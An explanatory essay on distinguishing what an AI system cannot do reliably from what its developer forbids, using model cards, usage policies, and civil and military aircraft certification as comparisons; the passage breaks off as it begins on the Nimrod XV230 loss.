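# Separating what an AI system cannot do reliably from what its developer forbids

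## Two kinds of limit on an AI system

AI developers publish two kinds of limit on their systems. Some are warnings that the system makes too many mistakes at a given task, and others are rules against using it for a given purpose, however well it would perform. Developers often put both in the same document and in much the same words. A hospital that reads "not for medical use" cannot tell from the phrase whether the developer doubts the system's performance or objects to the purpose. If the developer doubts its performance, the hospital can run tests, but tests would waste money if the developer objects to the purpose, because the hospital would still need permission.

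A *capability limit* is an evidence-backed statement that a system does not perform a task reliably enough under given conditions. A *use limit* is a rule against using a system for a particular purpose, whether or not it would perform well.

A hypothetical developer has its translation model translate 1,000 sentences from each of twenty languages and pays fluent speakers to check the results. For most languages, the checkers find serious mistakes in about 2% of the sentences, but for one language, L, they find them in 30%. The 30% figure is a fairly good statement of a capability limit because somebody else could repeat the test. It holds only for the kind of text the developer tested. If the sentences came from newspapers, the error rate for transcribed speech could be higher or lower and would have to be measured separately.

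The developer might add the line "not for asylum decisions" because of the 30% error rate. Many asylum seekers speak L, a 200-sentence interview transcript would have about 60 wrong sentences, and an officer could easily mistake a garbled date for a lie. In that case the line expresses a capability limit, and the developer can drop it once a later model handles L well enough (a 2% error rate would still leave four wrong sentences, which may be too many). But the developer might instead believe that a claim to refuge should never depend on a machine's output, or might not want to take part in border enforcement. Then the line is a use limit, regardless of the error rate. The developer could also have both kinds of reason, and the wording of the line doesn't show which apply.

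Real policies come close to this example. The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists "determining immigration, asylum, or citizenship status" among the uses for which a qualified person must review the output before anyone acts on it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions in migration without human review. Neither company bans asylum work outright, and neither ties its rule to an error rate. Anthropic also exempts work that feeds into a decision without recommending one. An officer who has Claude translate an applicant's statement, and then decides the case alone, is therefore probably outside the rule, even if the translation is poor. To learn that the translation might be unreliable, the officer would need a statement of Claude's capability limits.

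### Where developers write the limits down

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model and sets out its intended uses, test results and weak points. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break results down by group and condition, partly because researchers had found that commercial face analysis failed disproportionately often on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no way of knowing this beforehand. The card has an entry for "out-of-scope uses", which they modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. Their examples for it are capability limits, such as a note that an image classifier works only on black-and-white pictures.

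A *system card* is a long report that a large developer publishes when it releases a system, covering tests of capability, safety and behaviour. Simula, a research institute, compared several of these reports, and its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* treats them as technical accounts of how companies develop, evaluate and deploy their systems. The Anthropic card covers two forms of the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It released Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

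A *usage policy*, also called an acceptable use policy, lists what a developer's customers may and may not do. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers on how much they disclose, divides uses into permitted, restricted and prohibited. Restricted uses need extra scrutiny, such as the developer's permission or a separate contract. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to request policies and cards as separate items whenever they seek to buy a large language model, the kind of AI system that generates text. The requirement does not apply to national security systems.

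A *licence* is the legal permission to copy, alter and pass on a model. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer has no user accounts to suspend and often no practical way to see how people use the model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They found some form of model card for 498, an explicit licence for 425 and a usage policy for only 106. They describe the card as a source of information, the policy as a set of norms and the licence as legally binding, and they warn against treating the three as interchangeable. The licence can also undercut the policy. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under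 Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights without restricting what the model is used for. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves little legal room for the policy's restrictions.

The last document is the *contract* between a developer and its customers. Ordinary users accept one when they open an account. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the usage policy, so a user who breaks the policy also breaks the contract. Large customers may negotiate their own terms, and these negotiations can fail. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

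Mitchell and colleagues illustrated the model card with two single-purpose models, a smile detector and a detector of abusive comments. Many current systems are *general-purpose agents*, which carry out many kinds of task by taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. An agent working on an asylum file might translate the applicant's statement, look up reports on the country, fill in the form and submit it. Each step can have a different error rate, and submitting the form may break a rule that translating the statement does not. Anthropic makes customers responsible for all their agents' actions, including those taken through browsers and connected systems. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for agents, notes that two agents built on the same model can behave differently if their operators place them under different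 constraints. A card for the model would then describe only part of what either agent does.

### Four questions that sort a limit

Since the wording of a limit seldom settles which kind it is, it helps to ask what would happen to the limit under various circumstances:

1. What evidence would lift it?
2. Who may lift it?
3. Does it lapse when the model improves?
4. What follows if someone crosses it?

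Mitchell and colleagues give "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" as an example of an out-of-scope note (a token is a word or part of one). The note is about reliability, so anyone able to test the model can show that the note is out of date by finding good accuracy on short texts. A customer with solid results of its own can act on them without the developer's permission. If the next version of the model handles short texts well, the note is false and the developer should delete it. Until then, a customer who ignores the note gets unreliable answers. The customer may lose money as a result, and may have to explain the choice in court if somebody is harmed, but it has not broken any of the developer's rules.

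No accuracy score would lift Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, communications or associations. If anything, a model that tracks people better gives Anthropic more reason to keep the ban. The ban does not cover activities to which the monitored person has consented. Anthropic's example is fraud detection on an account whose holder has agreed to it, but such consent is not evidence of what the model can do. Only Anthropic may lift the ban, and it may write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers if it judges the terms and safeguards adequate. OpenAI reserves a similar power over some of its own rules, and its exceptions cover only the approved partner, use and conditions.

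The tracking ban also does not lapse when a better model comes out. Anthropic promises to update its policy as the technology and the risks change, so a new model may prompt a new rule, but somebody has to decide on it, and it could well be stricter. A customer who breaks the ban can expect a warning, slower service, or suspension or termination of access, even when the model has worked perfectly.

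"Not for setting drug doses" is harder to classify. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a survey of about 32,000 model cards, found a similar disclaimer, "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool", under the heading of limitations. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) reports that developers put uses out of scope either because they did not design the model for the situation or because they think the stakes are too high for AI. Either reason could explain the line on drug doses. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard written for the US standards agency NIST, defines separate fields for technical limitations and for terms and restrictions. It also defines a field for out-of-scope uses, for which the model is "inapplicable or inadvisable", so developers would not have to choose between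 the two reasons.

Suppose a large trial shows that the model's doses are at least as safe as those of hospital pharmacists, including for children and patients with failing kidneys. That would settle the doubt about reliability but not the question of who is responsible for the patient, which is a large part of what Anthropic's actual rule on dosing concerns. Under the rule, a qualified person, licensed where the law requires it, must review a recommended dose before the patient receives it as advice, and remains responsible for it. Anthropic specifies no error rate below which this review is no longer required. The patient must also be told that AI played a part.

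But the same policy also reflects doubts about reliability. When a model controls equipment that gives a patient a drug, Anthropic requires the equipment, or a controller independent of the model, to enforce any limit on the dose. This precaution makes sense only if the model might get the dose wrong. Other limits depend on the consequences of an error. Where the law allows it, an insurer may let Claude approve cover, without human review, for treatment that a clinician has ordered, but a human must review any refusal. The model might be equally accurate in approving and refusing, but a wrongful refusal harms the patient, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer money.

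The line on drug doses combines a claim that the model doses badly with a requirement that someone review its output. Researchers can overturn the claim, but only Anthropic can waive the requirement, and even then the law on who may prescribe still applies. A better model would remove the worry about wrong doses, but the requirement for a responsible person would remain. A clinic that skips the review may lose its account even if every dose was correct, and one that follows the rule may still harm a patient if the reviewer misses a mistake.

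People disagree about what developers should do about such entries, and there are three main positions. Some say developers should keep two separate records, as in civil aviation, where an aircraft's operating envelope (the conditions in which tests have shown that it flies safely) is separate from the decision about which missions it flies. Others say the developer should state how reliable the system is and let the law and the customer determine which uses are permitted. A third group says nobody can separate the two limits, because whoever calls a system "reliable enough" has already judged which mistakes are acceptable and for what purpose.

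## The case for separation: how civil aircraft limits are set and recorded

Suppose the developer of the translation model replaces "not for asylum decisions" with two entries. The first gives the model's error rate for L, the language it translates badly, with the kind of text tested, the date and the model version. The second is a rule against using the model to decide asylum claims, with the developer's reason. People who favour separate records expect four gains from a change like this.

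Critics could challenge each entry separately. A university could repeat the translation test with new sentences, and a refugee charity could argue about whether the company should take part in border enforcement. Neither challenge is effective against the single line, because the developer can defend it by citing whichever reason, the error rate or its principles, the critic has not disputed.

The entry about L could also lapse when a better version came out, while the rule stayed in place. Separate entries would let the right person lift each one. The engineers who ran the test should correct the figure, and whoever sets the company's policy should decide whether to change the rule. If a single line covers both, an engineer who deletes it because the translations have improved also grants a permission, perhaps without noticing.

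The fourth gain is that customers who reject the developer's rule can still learn the system's error rate. An immigration ministry may think a software company has no right to tell a state how to handle refugees. If the developer writes only "not for asylum decisions", the ministry may dismiss the rule as political and never learn how often the translations are wrong. If the developer records the error rate in a separate entry, the ministry can dispute the rule and still believe the figure, provided it trusts the developer not to have inflated the figure to support the rule.

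Civil aviation has kept records of roughly this kind for decades, and its regulations show how much work goes into a single number.

### From design load to red line

Engineers measure the load on a wing in multiples of the aircraft's weight, written as g. The wings carry 1 g in steady level flight and several times as much in a tight turn or a sharp pull-up. The *limit load* is the largest load designers expect in service. Section 25.303 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Factor of safety*, normally requires designers of large aircraft to multiply the limit load by 1.5 to get the *ultimate load*. The current rules for light aircraft in eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, use the same factor.

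A light aircraft with a limit load of 3.8 g, which is also the pilot's limit, therefore has an ultimate load of 3.8 × 1.5 = 5.7 g. Under an older version of the light-aircraft rules, *Factor of safety* (2008) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the structure must not suffer any harmful permanent bending at 3.8 g and must hold for at least three seconds at 5.7 g. Between those loads, the wing may bend permanently but must stay attached.

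Speed limits are set in a similar way. The designers choose a *design dive speed*, faster than the aircraft should ever go in normal flying, and show by calculation that the structure can withstand it. A test pilot then works up towards that speed. The older light-aircraft rule, *Airspeed limitations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, capped the never-exceed speed at 0.9 times the lower of the design dive speed and the highest speed shown in the test. A design dive speed of 200 knots therefore allowed a never-exceed speed of at most 180 knots. If the test pilot reached only 190 knots, the cap dropped to 171, even though the calculations showed that the structure could withstand 200.

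The rule for large helicopters, *Never-exceed speed* in the Code of Federal Regulations, still uses the 0.9 factor. Section 25.1505 of the same code, which covers large aeroplanes, sets no fixed fraction. It requires the maximum operating speed to be far enough below the dive speed to make it "highly improbable" that a crew will reach the dive speed by accident, and flight tests can show that the margin needs to be wider. Regulators chose the 1.5 and the 0.9, which no test could produce, and a more cautious regulator might have chosen different numbers.

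The last step is to mark the limit where the pilot can see it. *Aircraft Instrument Markings and Cockpit Placards*, from the EAA, an association of amateur aircraft builders, describes the usual marks on an airspeed indicator: a green arc for the normal range, a yellow arc for the caution range, a white arc for flying with the flaps out, and a red line at the never-exceed speed. In the example, the red line would be at 180 knots. That limit is based on a calculation at 200 knots, a dive test and a 10% margin, and it is the same whether the aircraft carries tourists or a surveillance camera.

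Pilots also benefit from knowing how the manufacturer set the maximum operating speed. Albright, who writes for pilots of fast aircraft, explains the steps because some crews who exceeded that speed reacted so abruptly that people got hurt. Test pilots had already flown the aircraft faster than the limit, so a gentle correction would have been enough.

### What goes into the flight manual

Manufacturers must supply a flight manual with each large aircraft. Under sections 25.1581 to 25.1585, printed with *Operating limitations* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the manual must include limits on speed, weight, engines, altitude, temperature and load. Manufacturers must leave out procedures that do not directly concern *airworthiness*, which is the fitness of an aircraft, as built and maintained, to fly safely within its limits. They must also visibly separate the material the regulator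 has approved from the rest.

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a limitation in its guidance for manufacturers, *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), as setting "the approved bounds of operation" of the aircraft or its systems. Figures for landing on slush or snow, which the rules do not require and the FAA has not approved, go in a different section labeled as guidance. A draft revision of *Airplane Flight Manual* prohibits even a blank page header on unapproved pages, because a reader could mistake the page for an approved one.

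In the draft, the FAA also advises manufacturers to avoid words like "must" and "prohibited" outside the limitations section, and not to use limitations to describe an aircraft's "shortcomings". A limitation should require the crew or the operator to do something. On a model card, by contrast, the limitations are often just the shortcomings, and the reader has to work out what to do about them.

New evidence can loosen or tighten these limits. Manuals normally cover runways with a slope of up to 2%, but the FAA may approve steeper ones if the manufacturer validates the effects. After engines on some Airbus jets stalled during takeoff in freezing fog, the FAA ordered operators to add a restriction to the manual, according to *Airbus Pilots Must Update Manuals After Freezing Fog Stalls* (2026). Limits can also change because of a fault in the manual itself. In *Airworthiness Directives; Embraer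 S.A* (2026), the FAA required changes for two Embraer models because of an inconsistency in the software that calculates takeoffs.

The limitations section of an aircraft's manual can include limits set to control noise rather than to reflect what the aircraft can physically do. Suppose a jet is strong enough to take off at 80 tonnes but meets the noise standard only at 76. *Manuals, markings, and placards* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the manual to list 76 tonnes as an operating limitation. The FAA lets manufacturers list the structural and noise weights separately, provided the manual makes clear that the lowest figure applies. Readers can then see that the structure could bear another four tonnes and that the lower limit is due to noise.

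The manual must also give the noise levels measured in certification, next to a statement that the FAA has not determined whether they are acceptable at any airport. The FAA vouches for the measurements but leaves the decision about acceptability to others. AI developers could adopt both practices without splitting their documents, by giving the reason beside each restriction and stating what cannot be concluded from a test result.

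### Demonstrated crosswinds

A crosswind blows across the runway and pushes a landing aircraft sideways. Manufacturers of large aircraft must show that each aircraft type can take off and land safely in one. The test wind must be at least 20 knots or a fifth of the aircraft's stall speed in the landing configuration, whichever is higher, but it need not exceed 25 knots. The stall speed is roughly the slowest speed at which the aircraft can still fly, so an aircraft that stalls at 110 knots needs a test wind of at least 22. In the test described in *Crosswind Certification* (Van Es, 2006), the crew makes three takeoffs and three landings, and the test pilots judge whether the aircraft was near the edge of what an ordinary pilot could control. If it was, the wind speed becomes a limitation. Otherwise the manual records it as a *demonstrated* value, which is for information only.

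Practically all large aircraft certified in the forty years before van Es wrote fell into the second group. The manual for the Boeing 737-400 gives a demonstrated crosswind of 35 knots and adds that Boeing does not consider this limiting on a dry runway with all engines running. Van Es points out that the aircraft does have a limit, but nobody found it during certification. The demonstrated figure often depends on the weather during testing. A manufacturer picks a windy place and a windy week, but the wind is weaker than it hoped and there is no time to wait for more. The figure also depends on how the wind is measured. One manufacturer used the wind speed from the control tower. Van Es reports that a rival's method, which uses the aircraft's own navigation system, would have added at least 10 knots to the figure for one of the first manufacturer's aircraft.

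The demonstrated value belongs to a third category, between "safe" and "forbidden", because it records how far somebody has tested. In a safety leaflet, the FAA (2022) tells pilots that an aircraft may be controllable in more wind than the handbook lists, but "you won't know without conducting some tests of your own".

AI documents could use an entry of this kind. The developer of the translation model might write that it had tested L on newspaper articles of up to 2,000 words, that the error rate did not rise with length, and that it had not tried longer texts. A customer with a 10,000-word transcript would then know that the developer had found no failure at that length but had not looked for one. If the developer instead wrote "not for texts over 2,000 words", the customer would probably assume that the model had failed on longer texts or that the developer objected to them. If the developer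 wrote nothing, the customer might assume that longer texts were fine.

One drawback of the category is that people misread it. The German accident investigation bureau surveyed 81 pilots from five airlines and found that a significant share did not clearly understand where the demonstrated value comes from. *Aeroplane Operations in Crosswind Conditions* (2014), from EASA, the European regulator, cites the survey and encourages airlines to consider publishing their own limits based on the demonstrated value. Even pilots who understand the value may find it unhelpful when deciding whether to land. Hirschman (2019), an editor at a magazine for student pilots, considers landing in a crosswind above the demonstrated 15 knots, with another airport 20 miles away. He complains that the handbook reads as if a lawyer wrote it, notes that the value is only advisory, and plans to land.

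In *Crosswind and Tailwind Takeoff and Landing Limitations* (1960), the FAA, then called the Federal Aviation Agency, proposed to remove the ambiguity by making the demonstrated values binding on airlines, because several crews had landed in stronger winds. Its 2012 guidance still excludes a demonstrated crosswind from the limitations unless the test showed it to be limiting.

Airlines set many of the limits that certification does not. Van Es surveyed operators around the world and found that most set crosswind limits no higher than the demonstrated value. All of them adjusted their limits for wet or contaminated runways, which certification does not cover, and most had lower limits for inexperienced pilots. Some set limits above the demonstrated value. Boeing had given them guidelines for this, based on simulator sessions and engineering judgement but no flight tests, and certification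 authorities criticised the approach.

An airline's own limit helps only if the crew knows it. In June 1999 an American Airlines jet landed at Little Rock, Arkansas, during a thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway, killing the captain and ten passengers. During the approach, the captain said the crosswind limit for a wet runway was 20 knots, and the first officer said it was 25. The first officer took out the manual, but the captain signalled to put it away. The limit for a wet runway in such poor visibility was 10 knots. Investigators listed continuing the landing above the company's limit as one of several contributing factors. A reliability figure that varies with conditions is more accurate than a single number, but it is easier to misremember.

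For automatic landings, the crosswind figure is always a limitation, even when tests suggest the aircraft could handle much more. The Boeing 767-400 has an automatic-landing limit of 25 knots, although it landed itself in 40 knots during flight tests. Van Es explains that manufacturers have little reason to certify automatic landing for strong winds, because certification takes a lot of time and money and airlines want the feature mainly for fog. Crews must obey the 767's 25-knot limit but not the 737's 35-knot figure, and neither figure marks the point at which the aircraft becomes unsafe.

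### How a limit becomes a rule

A separate provision makes it unlawful to fly past the red line. Section 91.9, *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* on eCFR, prohibits operating a civil aircraft without complying with the limitations in its approved flight manual, markings and placards. Engineers and test pilots establish the 180-knot limit under the design rules, and a pilot who deliberately flies at 190 breaks the operating rules. Repealing section 91.9 would not strengthen the wing or change the evidence for the limit, but pilots who exceeded it would no longer be violating that section.

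Section 91.9 allows an exception to one rule even though the capability limit behind it is unchanged. A helicopter should avoid a certain range of heights and speeds because a safe landing after an engine failure would be very difficult. A large helicopter with floats may pass through that range briefly while taking off or landing at a heliport built over water, if it could ditch safely there. Its ability to handle an engine failure is no better over water than over land, but the regulators relaxed the rule because the consequences of a failure would be milder.

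The FAA's guidance on tailwinds separates findings about what an aircraft can handle from permission to operate in those conditions. Aircraft manuals normally limit the tailwind for takeoff and landing to 10 knots. If a manufacturer has shown that its aircraft can handle more, the manual should give the higher figure, followed by the words "This finding does not constitute operational approval". An airline must still get approval to use the higher limit.

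Other rules depend little or not at all on what the aircraft can do. The same part of the law, *General Operating and Flight Rules* (2023) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers dropping objects and carrying narcotics, and narcotics on board do not affect how well an aircraft flies. Over a town, a pilot must generally stay 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 2,000 feet. Better engines would not remove that rule, though a companion rule requiring enough height for an emergency landing if an engine fails does depend on the aircraft's performance. Denk explains in notes on airspeed that air traffic controllers may also tell a pilot to hold 180 knots just to keep traffic apart. Even if that speed matched the aircraft's red line, the instruction would not be based on the wing's strength.

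The two kinds of limit can conflict. An aircraft's minimum safe speed for a particular operation may be higher than the general speed limit for air traffic, in which case the pilot may exceed that limit. This exception is workable because the crew can look up the minimum safe speed in a source independent of traffic management.

Civil aviation therefore separates the reasons for its two kinds of limit, and largely the people who set them, but both kinds are legally binding. Armed forces have procedures for knowingly accepting the risk of exceeding a limit, but a civil pilot may not exceed one just because the flight seems worth the risk. A pilot who ignores the red line risks a penalty as well as the aircraft, while a customer who ignores a model card's reliability warning breaks none of the developer's rules.

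Flight manuals also have outside checks that most AI documents lack. A pilot from the authorities joins the crosswind tests and makes the final decision on whether the wind was limiting. The immigration ministry that suspects a developer of inflating an error rate has no such official, so the fourth gain of separation is weaker for AI unless somebody independent repeats the test.

A developer and a customer could still write a rule like section 91.9 into their contract. A hospital might agree to use the translation model only for languages and kinds of text where its error rate had stayed below 2%, with an outside laboratory running tests to settle disputes. The clause would base an obligation on a reliability figure, which could still be corrected.

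## How armed forces certify aircraft and decide to exceed a limit

An armed force sometimes has a good reason to fly an aircraft in conditions its engineers consider unsafe. A patrol crew under fire may need a tighter turn than the manual allows, and a rescue may have to start before a flight test is possible. Military airworthiness systems therefore let a named official accept a known danger, and they record that decision separately from the engineers' finding about the aircraft.

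### Certifying a new camera pod

Suppose a US Navy patrol aircraft carries a 1,000-pound camera pod under one wing. The programme office, which buys and upgrades the aircraft, wants to fit a new pod weighing 1,080 pounds. NAVAIR (2016), the command that certifies naval aircraft, says in its process manual that a pod counts as a new configuration if its weight differs by more than 5% from the weight engineers originally certified. The new pod is 8% heavier, so the programme needs a new clearance. A 1,040-pound pod would pass on weight, but it would still count as a new configuration if its centre of gravity shifted by more than half an inch.

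The programme office cannot issue the clearance itself. The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) requires each service to have an airworthiness authority who is a general, an admiral or a civilian of equal standing. A technical authority must lead engineers who can assess aircraft independently. The organisation that runs the process must be "sufficiently independent of any acquisition program and operational influence". The programme office has a budget and a delivery date to meet, and the squadron has missions to fly, so both have reasons to want the pod to pass.

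The engineers first agree on a *certification basis*, the list of criteria the modified aircraft must meet. They normally draw it from a US military handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which pairs each criterion with a standard and a method of showing compliance. The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) follows the same handbook. For the pod, the list would include criteria for the strength of its mounting, vibration at high speed, and interference with the aircraft's radios.

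Under an older U.S. Air Force bulletin, the airworthiness authority approves the certification basis, and the programme's engineers then gather evidence and argue that the aircraft satisfies it. The authority reviews the same evidence and reaches its own finding. In the Navy, the programme team and the technical experts also negotiate a written plan listing the data the experts will need. This makes it harder for the programme to pick its evidence after seeing the results, although NAVAIR expects the plan to change as engineers learn more about the system.

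Some of the evidence already exists, because the FAA certified the original airliner. The Department of Defense allows its authorities to build on an FAA certificate, but they must first deal with any differences in configuration, flight profile, intended use and operating environment. For example, the military version may spend hours circling low over salt water, which airliners do not do. An army that buys a language model could treat the developer's test results in the same way, accepting the error rate for newspaper text and running its own tests on radio intercepts.

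As this example suggests, the engineers take the mission into account. The department defines an airworthiness assessment as an evaluation of an aircraft "for its intended mission", and NAVAIR wants engineers to re-examine planned air-show flights because the flight manual was not written for air shows. The engineers consider the mission because it changes the loads, heat and corrosion. Someone else decides whether the Navy should patrol that stretch of sea.

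### Scoring a hazard

Suppose the pod meets every criterion except one. Tests show that its mounting bracket could crack in steep turns, and an engineer calculates that if the pod broke off, it might hit the tail and bring the aircraft down. The programme must score this hazard under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E.

The standard has four levels of severity. A *catastrophic* hazard could cause a death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A *critical* one could permanently disable someone in part, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. *Marginal* hazards could cause an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of at least $100,000, and *negligible* hazards could do less harm than that. Slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, show how severity combines with probability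 to give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

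The risk level determines who must sign to accept it. The service's acquisition executive, its most senior buying official, accepts High risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager accepts Medium and Low. A representative of the people who will fly the aircraft must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, according to the standard as quoted by AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. Since 2007 the department has required the signature before the hazard can endanger anyone.

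A falling pod could kill the crew, so the hazard is catastrophic. The engineers estimate a 3 in 1,000 chance of a pod falling from a given aircraft during its service life. That is "occasional" in the standard's example figures, which put the range at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A catastrophic hazard with an occasional probability is a High risk. The programme manager can't accept a High risk, so he or she looks for ways to reduce it.

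The cheapest option is to limit crews to less than 2 g when they carry the pod, instead of the aircraft's normal 2.5 g. The estimated chance then falls to 1 in 5,000, which makes the hazard "remote" and the risk Serious. A stronger bracket would cost more and take a year. If it brought the chance below one in a million, the hazard would be "improbable" and the risk Medium, and the programme manager could sign for it. The risk would never reach Low, because the matrix has no Low entry for a hazard that can kill, however unlikely it is.

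In these example figures, the "remote" band runs from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. A bracket with a 1 in 900,000 chance of failure would get the same Serious rating as the one at 1 in 5,000, despite being 180 times less likely to fail. An official who sees only the word "Serious" would miss that difference, so the file needs to include the estimate itself.

The probability estimate also determines who can accept the risk. A programme manager, who has a schedule to keep, can accept a deadly hazard without asking anyone more senior if the engineers call it "improbable". The matrix gives little protection unless somebody outside the programme checks the probabilities. According to another U.S. Air Force bulletin, programmes must prepare a fuller assessment for Serious and High risks, in a form they can send to the official who accepts the risk and then to the airworthiness authority.

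The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so no fixed number makes flying acceptable. The engineers supply the estimate of 1 in 5,000, and an official decides whether the pod is worth that risk. If accidents or crew reports later show that the estimate was wrong, the programme has to correct it and get the revised risk accepted.

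### The clearance and the decision to fly

Once the programme executive officer has accepted the Serious risk, the Navy's airworthiness office can issue a *flight clearance*, a formal document that lists the limits for one configuration. Here the configuration includes the new pod, and the limit is 2 g. An interim clearance expires on a set date or when stated conditions are met. A permanent clearance is the aircraft's flight manual or an equivalent. If more than one clearance applies to an aircraft, the crew must follow the strictest limits.

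The office can also issue a temporary restriction when it finds a problem with an aircraft already in service. NAVAIR wants the notice to contain the restriction, the reason for it and the conditions for lifting it. For example, a notice might limit an aircraft to 2 g with a new pod, because the bracket may crack, until a stronger bracket is fitted. The squadron then knows what would end the limit. Few AI documents include that information, although one sentence would be enough.

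A clearance does not order or allow anybody to go on a mission. The first entry in NAVAIR's chapter on what a clearance is not is that it does not "authorize operation of the aircraft system". It also does not assign crews, authorise a test flight or guarantee that the pod will work. The Navy could clear a pod whose camera takes useless pictures, as long as the pod stays attached and does not interfere with the aircraft.

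That last exclusion limits the comparison with AI. Airworthiness is about whether an aircraft can fly safely, whereas most capability limits on an AI model are about whether its answers are right. An AI system that met only a standard like airworthiness could run without crashing the network and still mistranslate a third of the messages it received. The closer military equivalent is *operational testing*, in which testers check whether equipment works for its intended users under realistic conditions.

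Suppose a detachment in a war zone wants to turn at 2.5 g with the pod on, to evade missiles, before the stronger bracket arrives. Its commander cannot waive the 2 g limit, because flying outside the approved envelope requires another interim clearance. The engineers would assess the request with the original estimate of 3 in 1,000, which makes the risk High, and they might refuse. NAVAIR requires every crewed aircraft to be airworthy, and it mostly reserves clearances that leave airworthiness in doubt for test flights, some drones and some contractors' aircraft. When it issues one, it documents the risks, and whether to fly becomes "an operational risk-based decision".

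When there is no time for an assessment, Department of Defense policy tells airworthiness authorities to give commanders a way to carry out missions while taking practical steps to reduce the risk. The provision is broad, and a commander in a hurry could abuse it, but even then the commander knows that the assessment has not been done.

The tolerance for failure can vary while the certification method stays the same. NAVAIR, for example, accepts that drones may have a higher chance of catastrophic failure than crewed aircraft. With nobody on board, a crash may cost only money, although officials must still identify and accept the danger to people on the ground. Buyers of small drones outside the usual programmes also need an interim flight clearance, according to a U.S. Navy briefing.

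An armed force could handle the translation model from the earlier sections in much the same way. Suppose it has only four human interpreters and has to evacuate civilians from a city where most people speak L, the language in which the model makes serious mistakes in 30% of sentences. An officer might sign a document accepting the 30% error rate for directions to the airfield but not for identifying suspects. The recorded error rate would remain 30%, and anyone who later asked why a family went to the wrong gate could find out what the officer knew and who had agreed to the risk.

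### Permission to use force

The patrol aircraft may also carry a missile, which has its own limits on the speed and height at which the crew can release it safely. Whether the crew may fire at a particular boat depends on the *rules of engagement*, orders that specify when and against whom a military may use force. A government can tighten these rules overnight after a ceasefire without changing the missile's reliability.

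Lawyers review a new weapon before the armed forces adopt it, to check that it is not inherently unlawful, for example because nobody can aim it at a specific military target. Separately, they advise commanders on particular attacks. The review depends partly on how well the weapon performs, since a missile that often misses may be hard to use lawfully near civilians, but even an accurate missile can be the wrong choice for a given attack.

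*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, sets both kinds of limit. It replaced a 2012 version and covers weapons with some autonomy, up to those that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force. Developers must also show through realistic testing that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get input from an operator.

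A laboratory can measure how often a weapon strays outside its area, but no test result would remove the duty to leave room for human judgement. Performance can still matter, because the directive's word "appropriate" allows for two views. Some officers would argue that a weapon that had never misidentified a target in ten years needed less supervision than a new one. Others would say that a person should make the decision to kill however well the machine performs.

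Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the official in charge of research at the first stage and the official in charge of acquisition at the second. Policy, military and technical officials therefore approve the weapons together, whereas the Navy separates the clearance of an aircraft from the order to fly it.

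A ship's defensive gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision is exempt from these approvals, provided it targets objects and not people. Approval effectively lapses if the developers substantially change the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment, or expect different countermeasures. A weapon approved for the open sea might therefore need a new review before anyone used it in a harbour, even if its software had not changed.

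Outsiders disagree about how much the directive restrains anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review set up in 2012. An official asked about this in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons. Reviews may have happened in secret, or programmes may have stayed within the exemptions. Supporters of the 2023 version told Breaking Defense that it made the process clearer without adding major new limits. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argued that the definitions needed updating because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. People who disagree about that will also disagree about which systems need the review.

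### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a British surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could reach Kandahar, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

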